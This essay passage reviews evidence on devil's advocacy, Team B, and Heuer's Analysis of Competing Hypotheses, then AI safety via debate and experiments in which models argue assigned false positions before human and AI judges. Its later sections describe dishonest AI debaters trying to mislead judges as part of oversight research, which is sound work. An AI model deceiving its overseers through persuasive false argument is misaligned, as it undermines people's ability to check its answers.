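Most members of Team B seem to have believed what they wrote, unlike the CIA analysts whom Hayden ordered to argue that the building at Al Kibar was not a reactor. Team B is therefore mainly a test of advocates whom the organisers chose because they already held a view. It is weaker evidence of what happens when someone has to argue an assigned position, although the agreement to write a "lawyer's brief" made the exercise more like assigned argument.

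Because Team B's members were sincere, the contest had some of the advantages that psychologists attribute to sincere dissent. The members knew the subject, cared about it and kept pressing their case. They also disagreed among themselves. Graham said the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a "fringe benefit", while Vogt thought the Soviet Union preferred to avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But both men considered the NIEs too complacent, so their disagreement stayed within a narrow range.

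Choosing panel members for their views also removed much of the information that sincere dissent usually provides. People picked because they think an estimate is too low will almost certainly say so, whether or not they are right. Suppose 10 of 100 qualified experts think the estimate is too low. A panel of five drawn only from those ten will be unanimous, and a reader who does not know how they were chosen may think expert opinion has turned against the estimate. The reader can learn only from the quality of the panel's arguments, as with an appointed devil's advocate.

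Team B recommended repeating the experiment, perhaps every second year at first, with different members each time. The new teams' reports would go straight to the president and the secretaries of state and defence, and no agency could revise them. This would protect dissent from officials who wanted to soften it, but changing the members would not be enough if the organisers kept choosing people with the same opinion. The committee's broader panels would avoid that problem, though a broad panel may negotiate another compromise like the NIE. Two separate panels, one arguing that the official estimate was too high and the other that it was too low, would have kept the arguments sharp without requiring anyone to guess in 1976 which way the next error would go.

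## Weighing rival hypotheses without an opponent

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) so that one person could use a table to resist a favourite explanation. He published it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which attributes many mistakes to analysts interpreting new information through the explanation they already have, when they should use it to question that explanation.

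British and American government handbooks now recommend the method. The US government's 2009 *Tradecraft Primer* calls it highly effective for large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the primer cites no evidence for this claim.

### The eight steps

Suppose a country has moved tanks to its border and an analyst has to explain why. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides this task into eight steps.

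The analyst first lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. Here the explanations might be a training exercise, a bluff to win concessions, and an attack. Heuer advises against dropping an explanation merely because nothing supports it yet. A well-planned deception, for instance, will leave little evidence.

The second step is to list the evidence, including the analyst's own assumptions and the absence of anything that should be visible if one of the explanations were true.

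In the third step, the analyst puts the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges, row by row, how well each item fits each explanation. Heuer does not prescribe a notation, but later versions of the method use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks have moved close to the border | +1 | +1 | +1 |
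| State television has shown the tanks | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| The army has brought in supplies of blood | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| The government gave no notice of an exercise | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total of the minus scores** | **−3** | **−1** | **−2** |

The fourth step is to tidy the table. The tanks' position fits all three explanations equally well, so the analyst moves that row to a separate list. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

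Next the analyst adds up only the minus scores in each column. The bluff has the least evidence against it, so it becomes the tentative favourite. Heuer ignores the plus scores at this point because an analyst can list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable explanation, but hard evidence against one is difficult to find.

The sixth step is to ask how much the conclusion depends on a few items. If the television footage is part of a deception, the analyst should delete its row. No remaining evidence then counts against the attack, and it becomes the leading hypothesis. The method is most useful here, because the analyst now knows that the footage needs checking.

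In the last two steps, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is, not just the favourite, and names future events that would change their mind.

Heuer called the count of minuses in the matrix a rough ranking and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." An analyst who disagrees with the result has presumably left something out of the matrix and should add it.

Heuer thought ACH would have helped in 1998, when American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon. An analyst using the method would have had to list the possibility that India was secretly preparing a test, and then ask whether the United States could expect to see any evidence of it. That is a good question, but Heuer chose the example after India had tested, so it doesn't show how often the same question would have led analysts to suspect a hidden test that nobody was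 planning.

### Where counting departs from probability

ACH has no place for the starting probability, meaning how likely an explanation was before the new evidence arrived.

Suppose hypothesis A starts with a probability of 90 per cent and hypothesis B with 10 per cent. A report arrives that had a 40 per cent chance of appearing if A is true and an 80 per cent chance if B is true. An analyst marks it as evidence against A and for B. A now has one mark against it and B has none, so the count favours B.

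Working with odds, as in the earlier example of the dissenter, gives a different answer. The analyst was right that the report counts against A, but it only halves the odds (40/80), from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. A is still about 82 per cent likely. After two more independent reports of the same strength, A would still be slightly more likely than B, at 53 per cent, and only a fourth report would make B more likely.

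Heuer does suggest an optional refinement, in which the analyst fills each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. This gives the 40 and 80 per cent in the example, but not the 90 and 10.

Ignoring the plus scores can also lose information. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. One hypothesis scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, meaning that four items strongly support it and one counts strongly against it. A rival scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. When only the minus scores count, the rival wins by −1 to −2, although almost nothing supports it. They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a general law but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence analysts mostly ask about particular events, such as whether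 Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one piece of contrary evidence seldom settles such a question.

The result can also depend on how readily an analyst uses the strongest score, −2. In another example from the same article, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count rather more heavily against B, yet they reach three different conclusions. All three give A a total of −5. The first scores each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so favours A. The second gives two scores of −2 and one of −1, which makes a tie. The third, who uses −2 sparingly, scores each item as −1, for a total of −3, and so favours B. (The article reverses the first and last outcomes, but this doesn't change the fact that the analysts disagree.)

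Finally, the count treats every row as separate evidence. If two newspapers print the same rumour and an analyst gives each its own row, the analyst counts the rumour twice. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment the two ran with Irwin, in which people using ACH tended to count two facts that always went together as separate evidence. People made this mistake more often when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

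Counting and calculation will still tend to agree when one explanation has much more evidence against it than the others and none was far more likely at the outset. Whether ACH helps therefore depends on how people use it and on what they would do without it.

### Early tests of bias

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran the 2000 study of military analysts that RAND's review cites as having mixed results. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) mentions only that Folker found a significant advantage over less formal approaches.

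*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether ACH reduces the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The study appeared again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. The researchers asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags too hard, a spark from static electricity, and sabotage by the gun captain.

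All 24 participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three causes after each round. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the first two rounds favoured the ramming and the sabotage, and most of the evidence against them appeared in the later rounds. Twelve participants filled in an ACH table as they read, and the other twelve filled it in at the end.

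People gave more weight to evidence that agreed with their current beliefs. They discounted contrary evidence but did not misread it as support. ACH reduced this bias only among people who had never worked as analysts. According to Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, one reason is that the experienced people were less biased to begin with. ACH also did not appear to make anyone more willing to switch to a different explanation.

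Dividing the participants by both experience and method left about six people in each group, so the difference between novices and analysts could easily be due to chance. The experiment also could not measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

In 2016, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government was teaching its analysts. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) describes the task, a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. ACH did not significantly change confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The possibility that somebody was lying most affected how credible they found the information. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a large benefit, but less than an even chance of detecting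 a medium-sized one.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative test used a problem with a calculable answer. Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average, to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or whatever method they liked. The ACH group had half a day's training just before the test, and the others had theirs afterwards.

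The analysts read about a prisoner from an imaginary region with four tribes. They learned each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve traits were in each tribe. For example, 10 per cent of the Acanda were under 40, compared with 90 per cent of the Conda. They also learned which traits the prisoner had, and then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers treated the traits as independent and calculated that Conda was the most likely tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

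The trained analysts were much better at judging how useful the evidence was. Their ratings of the traits correlated at 0.68 on average with a mathematical measure of how much each trait helped, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts. Yet their probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the untrained group. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment is much better evidence that ACH failed to help than that it did harm.

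The analysts trained in ACH seem to have been unable to use what they noticed about the traits' usefulness. Among the untrained analysts, those who judged usefulness better also gave more accurate probabilities, but the ACH group showed almost no such connection.

Both groups gave incoherent answers. Their probabilities for the four tribes added up to 154 per cent on average without ACH and 177 per cent with it.

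Dhami and colleagues read what the same 50 people had written while they worked.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used all twelve traits | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
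| Named the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(The untrained group's totals are lower in the last two rows because the researchers could not score everyone's notes.)

The training led people to overlook less and made them far more likely to test their conclusions, but they also mostly forgot about the starting probabilities, which the method leaves out. These effects may have cancelled out, leaving both groups not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

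Sixteen of the 25 analysts in the untrained group drew a table without being told to. So the comparison is largely between analysts who had learned Heuer's rules for using a table and analysts who made up their own.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule, which is to add up only the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides. A defender of ACH could reasonably say that the experiment barely tested it, but we can work out what would have happened if the analysts had followed the rule. An analyst following it might give a tribe −2 for every fact about the prisoner that had a 10 per cent chance of being true of one of its members, −1 for every fact with a 25 per cent chance, and nothing for the rest.

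| Tribe | Share of population | ACH score | Probability from the traits alone | Probability from traits and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | −7 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | −7 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | −7 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | −7 | 15% | 31% |

All four tribes tie, which may be why 20 of the 25 trained analysts ranked at least two tribes equal, compared with three of 16 untrained analysts. Someone who combined the traits perfectly but ignored the population shares would have chosen the Acanda, the least likely tribe.

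The count in the table is exactly tied, so better training in the counting rule would not have produced the right answer, and the analysts' failure to follow the rule can't explain why ACH didn't help. But a tied problem is also a harsh test of the method. It would have been more informative to give the same analysts several problems, including some where the count pointed to the right tribe.

### Doubtful sources

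In real intelligence work, nobody supplies exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel wrote six cases with vague evidence and sources of varying quality. In each case, participants had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The 227 participants were Canadian university graduates, not intelligence analysts.

In one case, a background check found that the suspect was "likely" a street artist. An informant of unknown reliability agreed, but a completely reliable informant said the suspect was a gang member. In a sample table from the experiment, the gang hypothesis receives penalties of 2 for the background check and 0.5 for the first informant, while the street artist hypothesis receives a penalty of 4 for the reliable informant. ACH favours the gang hypothesis because its total penalty is lower, at 2.5 compared with 4.

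Probability theory can agree with this. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75 per cent and thinks one informant is right 55 per cent of the time and the other 95 per cent. The odds that the suspect is a street artist start at 3 to 1. The weak informant's report multiplies them by 55/45 and the reliable informant's by 5/95, which leaves a 16 per cent chance that he is a street artist and an 84 per cent chance that he is in a gang. The count leads to the same answer, but nobody can work out from "2.5 to 4" whether the probability is 55 per cent or 95.

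Before seeing the cases, participants said what they took each verbal label to mean. The researchers used these answers to calculate what each person should have concluded. About 65 per cent of the time, participants favoured the hypothesis that their own calculated result supported, whether or not they used ACH. Both groups' judgements were also much too close to 50–50.

The six cases formed three pairs. The cases in each pair were identical except that the evidence for the two hypotheses was swapped, so a consistent person's probabilities should have swapped too. Participants' probabilities were off by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it. The 4-point gap was small and fell just short of statistical significance, but there was no sign that ACH made people more consistent, which is the most obvious advantage to expect from a structured method.

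People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, their claim that someone is a street artist should favour neither hypothesis. But participants scored such claims as favouring the hypothesis the informant named, about a third as strongly as they would have for a perfectly reliable source.

### Do analysts need the cure?

Heuer designed ACH for people who collect support for a favourite answer and neglect the evidence against it. In a study published in 2024, researchers tested whether people reason this way, using 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. They chose problems that would produce different patterns of answers depending on whether a person counted only supporting evidence, counted only contrary evidence or balanced the two. Two-thirds of the participants balanced the evidence. About a fifth relied on supporting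 evidence alone, and nine people relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes.

The researchers then changed how credible the items were. Almost everyone who balanced the evidence changed their answer when they should have, but only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence did. Nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the rule may attract a particular kind of person. Still, an agency that replaces balancing with Heuer's count may be teaching some of its analysts to abandon a good habit.

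The same researchers tested the layout of the table on 161 students and staff at a British university. Most people chose the answer with more evidence both for and against it when the hypotheses were in columns, as Heuer recommends, but most chose the other answer when the hypotheses were in rows. The researchers think it is easier to read all the evidence about one hypothesis from left to right than to keep track of several hypotheses while reading down a page. If the result holds up, swapping the table's rows and columns would be a very easy improvement.

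In 2021, Stromer-Galley and colleagues published a flexible technique that departs further from Heuer's design. It has no table and lets supporting evidence affect the ranking, so good results with it would not show that ACH works.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tried improving the analysts' probabilities after they had finished, without asking them to think again.

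The first step was to make each person's four probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Suppose an analyst gives 20, 30, 40 and 30, which makes 120. The method finds the four numbers that add up to 100 with the smallest sum of squared differences from the originals. It takes 5 points off each, leaving 15, 25, 35 and 25. This method cut the average error across participants from 23 percentage points to 15. The simpler method of dividing each number by the total did slightly better, with an error of 13. Correction also removed nearly all of the gap between the groups, so the ACH group's larger error had come mainly from probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

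Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts then cut the error to 9 points, 61 per cent below its original level.

Averaging works when people err in different directions. If the right figure is 46 per cent and two analysts say 20 and 60, they are wrong by 26 and 14 points, but their average of 40 is wrong by only 6. If they say 60 and 80, their average of 70 is wrong by 24 points, the same as their average individual error. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from the first two or three analysts, so an agency would not need a large group. Judges on an AI debate panel also have to err in different directions, which is hard to achieve if every judge is a copy of one model.

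These improvements are less impressive than they sound. The next table adds two estimates that require no analysis, both calculated from the article's figures.

| Estimate | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Individual analysts | 23 |
| Individual analysts, corrected to add up to 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |
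| All 50 analysts, corrected and averaged | 9 |

Giving 25 per cent as every answer would have been more accurate than the typical analyst, even after correction. Copying the population shares from the question paper and ignoring all the information about the prisoner would have done about as well as the average of all 50 analysts. Correction and averaging worked partly by pulling extreme answers towards the middle, which happened to be near the truth on this problem. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, and warned against calling the result the wisdom of crowds.

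The more analysts the researchers averaged together, the closer the average came to ranking the four tribes in the right order. Averaging random numbers could not have done this. Each analyst knew a little about which tribe was likelier, and the average combined that knowledge. The population shares, by contrast, put the Dengo first.

A different correction uses an agency's forecasting record. If events that its analysts call 70 per cent likely happen 85 per cent of the time, the agency can report 85 when they say 70. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that strategic intelligence forecasts were underconfident in this way, and that making them more extreme removed much of the problem. This correction requires that someone has recorded numerical forecasts and checked them against what happened.

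Some evidence also comes from inside the agencies. Stastny and Lehner compared ordinary intelligence forecasts with those of a classified prediction market, where American analysts traded on the same questions, and the market was substantially more accurate. The analysts could see the combined estimate as they traded, so averaging alone does not explain the market's accuracy.

Statistical correction can't supply an explanation that nobody thought of or reveal that a source is lying. If every agency in 2002 had assigned a high probability to Iraq having chemical weapons, the average would have been high too.

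### What defenders can still say

Defenders of ACH have three replies to these results. One is that half a day is too little training. Dhami and colleagues accept that they tested the method as people use it, and call for tests of the method as Heuer designed it. But half a day is what a real intelligence organisation gave its own analysts, and others also depart from Heuer's instructions. In its handbook, British defence intelligence tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, which brings back the supporting evidence that Heuer left out. Army intelligence officers in a 2007 study resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. ACH may still be a good method if it needs much more training than agencies provide, but agencies should not expect its benefits until they provide that training.

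They also object that the problems were artificial, because real analysts don't have a complete list of explanations and exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues answer that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. That answer is persuasive about the scoring, which can only get harder when the evidence is unclear, but much less so about the first step, listing the possible explanations. These experiments all told people what the possible answers were, so none could show whether ACH leads analysts to think of an explanation they would otherwise miss. The WMD Commission criticised analysts for that failure over Iraq. An experiment could quite easily test whether ACH helps by leaving the right answer off the list and counting how many people in each group added it.

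The remaining reply is that even a wrong conclusion is easier to correct when the analyst has left a record. Heuer calls the table an "audit trail". A manager can see which items an analyst relied on, and two analysts who disagree can find the row they disagree on. In the tank example, a colleague who expects an attack could point to the television footage instead of arguing about the whole assessment.

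This works only if the table contains the analyst's real reasons. Nine of the 25 analysts trained in ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their final table, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently. A reviewer reading those nine tables would have been checking an argument that the analyst had not followed. But a reviewer who compared the table with the conclusion could easily spot the mismatch and ask about it. None of these experiments gave the finished tables to reviewers to see whether they found mistakes, which is the test this defence of ACH most needs.

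The closest study is a small one from 2008 by Convertino and colleagues, in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Dhami and colleagues report that all the groups still favoured the explanation that the early evidence had supported, and that the bias was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs. Nine groups can't settle much, particularly with no comparison group working without a table. But the result resembles that of the hidden-profile experiments, where groups did better if their members disagreed at the start. A shared table lets members record objections, but they still have to come up with the objections themselves.

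## AI debate with assigned positions

In AI debate, an opponent supplies the objections that an analyst filling in an ACH table has to think of alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

### The 2018 proposal

In the proposed game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which system said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each system for winning, and one system's win is the other's loss. After training, developers can use the systems' answers without running a debate each time.

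Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but if both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the rest, because a debater with a better reply would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who cannot tell whether a move is good can still see who won.

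An opponent can help a judge check a claim that the judge couldn't check alone. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them all, but can ask Alice how many are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her figure for either the lower half or the upper half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over one number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

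Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can do only quick calculations and hears one system's case can settle problems in the class NP, whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and no training method produces perfect debaters.

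The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is plainly true in the prime number example, where Bob can always point to the half containing the mistake, but it is less obvious elsewhere. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument whose flaw nobody could locate, even if the honest debater was sure there was one. Irving and colleagues also note in the 2018 proposal that human judges tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, and that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind.

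### Who chose the answers

The debaters in the original proposal choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues counted this as an advantage over a courtroom or a debating competition, because training would not reward a system for defending a false claim it had been assigned. They hoped both systems would learn to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

The experiments introduced assigned positions. In the first, two programs saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. The researchers assigned one program to argue for the correct digit and the other to argue for a wrong one. The programs took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels and 88.9 per cent from the pixels the debaters chose, even though the researchers counted a digit as a loss if any of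 the nine possible lies would have succeeded. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the judge's accuracy was 74.4 per cent. Committing to a digit made lying harder because the liar could no longer switch to another one that fitted the pixels already revealed.

The researchers assigned the sides to find out what training would teach. If an honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to win should learn it. They also assigned sides because human debaters might all prefer to tell the truth, which would leave no lies to test.

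Later experimenters have also needed the debaters to disagree. Two capable systems that choose freely will often give the same answer, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. Assigning one debater the true answer and the other a false one guarantees a disagreement on every question, and a judge who learns nothing from the debate will be right half the time. But this also means that one debater is always wrong, which may be quite unlike a debate between systems that pick their own positions.

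### How an assigned debate runs

Carro and colleagues used a typical version of the assigned procedure. They took a pair of statements, one true and one false, and assigned one to each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy wrote an opening argument of up to 100 words without seeing the other's. In the second and third rounds, the copies read each other's previous arguments and replied simultaneously. Writing simultaneously matters because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The researchers also made a second version of every debate with the arguments in the opposite order, in case judges favour whichever side they read first. A judge who had already picked one of the statements then read the debate and picked again.

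Models trained to be truthful do not reliably argue the false side. A model told to defend a false statement may interpret it so generously that it ends up agreeing with its opponent in different words. One false statement used by Carro and colleagues was that in the 1970s the United States paid for research into supersonic passenger flight and gave up after concluding that it was not viable. A truthful model could defend most of that, since the government did fund a supersonic airliner and cancel it. Carro and colleagues therefore told their debaters to keep to a broader position throughout, and the debater on the false side had to argue that nobody had managed to build aircraft that could fly reliably at supersonic speeds.

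The instruction keeps the two sides' positions distinct, but it also weakens the false side's case. In the published sample debate, the honest debater simply pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. A liar free to choose the most defensible version of the false statement would have been harder to catch, so these debates may overstate the advantage of honesty.

### Evidence that the judge cannot see

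The early experiments with written debates used questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges arguments of only one or two turns and limited time to skim the story. Those debates did not significantly improve accuracy, as Julian Michael and colleagues recount in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Michael's team hid the story from the judge, let the debaters quote from it, and let the judge question them. Judges in this setup did better with debate than with assigned consultancy.

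In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue about stories that the judges could not read. They made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model rated highest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants arguing alone became more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence for the central claim, because extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

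But part of the gain may come simply from learning what is in the story. The researchers' software also checked the quotations, so debaters could not invent them. Irving and colleagues had noted that debate needs such evidence, since nobody can usefully argue about how a coin landed if the coin stays covered. The Google DeepMind study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues included mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate still beat assigned consultancy on these, but it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Carro and colleagues add that debate in that study could make a judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

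Hidden text is also an imperfect stand-in for the problem that Irving and colleagues wanted to solve. An AI system far more capable than its supervisor might have read the same documents as the supervisor but reasoned about them better, and then no quotation would settle the question.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had views on the subject. From 650 candidates they recruited 68 American judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters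 or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The models had relevant sources to cite.

| Judges | Debate: correct before and after | Assigned consultancy: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Each figure in the bottom row comes from 448 sessions, and each of the others from between 216 and 232.

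Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 percentage points, but that figure is the final gap between debate and consultancy. Debate itself improved both groups by about 7 points, while the lone consultant made mainstream judges worse and sceptics slightly better. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because a statistical model that allowed for repeated answers from the same person did not find it significant (p = 0.13).

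Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because the consultant argues for a falsehood half the time. The published breakdown implies that judges were right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood, which averages to the 60 per cent in the table. Consultants arguing for a falsehood talked judges out of a right answer in 71 of 140 sessions. If the consultant had argued for the truth 70 per cent of the time and judges had responded in the same way, they would have done as well as they did with debate. Any comparison with open consultancy therefore needs to account for how often the consultant argues for the truth.

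Debate also improved calibration, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one advocate. Judges therefore did worse after consultancy than if they had always said 50 per cent, and only slightly better than that after debate. Both groups were overconfident, particularly when they claimed to be more than 80 per cent sure.

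Debate's overall advantage of 10 points is large enough to take seriously, but the 448 sessions came from far fewer judges. The average number of sessions per judge implies that about 68 people judged the consultancy sessions and about 50 judged the debates. A few gullible or careful judges could therefore shift the totals more than they could if each session had a different judge.

The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports that debate's advantage over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The COVID-19 advantage was 10 points, so the climate advantage was presumably close to 4. An advantage of 4 points could easily be due to chance, even with as many sessions as the COVID-19 study had.

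### People who knew little about the subject

The most recent human evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who chose subjects on which most people have weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, so the main results rest on far fewer people. The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate is based on 92 people, each of whom read one debate, and the fall from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after assigned consultancy is based on 80.

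The totals conceal what happened to individual judges, which is more revealing.

| What the judge heard | Began wrong and switched to the right answer | Began right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| One assigned consultant | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The consultant changed the minds of about two-fifths of people, whether they had started out right or wrong. Debate changed fewer minds, mostly those of people who had started out wrong. Debate therefore did more than unsettle people, which would have made those who started out right switch about as often as those who started out wrong.

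The change in accuracy was about 19 percentage points better with debate than with consultancy, and a rough calculation from the same counts gives a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 36 points. Debate probably worked better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The comparison is also imperfect because people questioned the consultant in a chat but only read the debates.

It is less clear that the judges became accurate, since random guessing could quite plausibly produce 53 right answers out of 92. They started below 50 per cent partly because of how the researchers built the questions. Each false statement fitted a mistaken general belief, for instance that nobody has achieved controlled fusion on Earth, and about half the judges held the mistaken belief for their topic. Those 45 judges went from 20 to 44 per cent correct, while the 47 who began with the true general belief went from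 62 to 70 per cent. Debate weakened the influence of the mistaken beliefs, but more than half of the judges who began with one still answered wrongly. Neither group is large enough for its own change to be statistically reliable.

Some of the answers are also debatable. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources they considered reliable, and no outside expert checked them. One of the "false" beliefs is that nobody has yet made an artificial human organ by 3D printing. Many biologists might agree with it if "organ" means one that a surgeon could transplant.

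Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, although accuracy did not improve, and only from 58 to 68 after debate. Judgments made with high confidence after a debate were more often right. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61 per cent of all judgments were right, compared with 75 per cent of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Only about a quarter of judgments reached that level, so anyone relying on it would need another way to settle the rest.

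### AI models as judges

When AI models read the same debates, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 gave 11 more right answers out of 198, which is just statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 gave 12 fewer out of 190, which is not significant (p = 0.068). Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. Each model was given nearly every debate twice, once in each order, so these totals cover only about 100 different questions.

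Three small open models all got worse. Gemma-3-4b, the most affected, dropped from 72 per cent to 48, which is no better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in capability to need their help, and the small models may be too weak to follow their arguments. The human judges don't fit this explanation well, because they improved even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the widest.

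In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 was right 90 per cent of the time after the debates and people were right 58 per cent of the time, so the title does not mean that people made better judges. The larger AI models had probably seen the facts in training, which left them little to learn from a debate and more correct answers to abandon. They might behave quite differently on a question whose answer no model has seen.

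To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told models to hold either the true or the false general belief before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief after debate. Its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent with the false belief and rose from 91 to 93 per cent with the true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself a little, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 4 to 20 per cent. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they heard good reasons, so a model that kept its assigned view was following instructions rather than showing prejudice. Rahman and colleagues used a milder version, giving GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 opinions of their human judges. It was right after 78.5 per cent of debates, compared with 69.8 per cent without those descriptions, so an assigned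 personality does not always make a model a worse judge.

### Several judges

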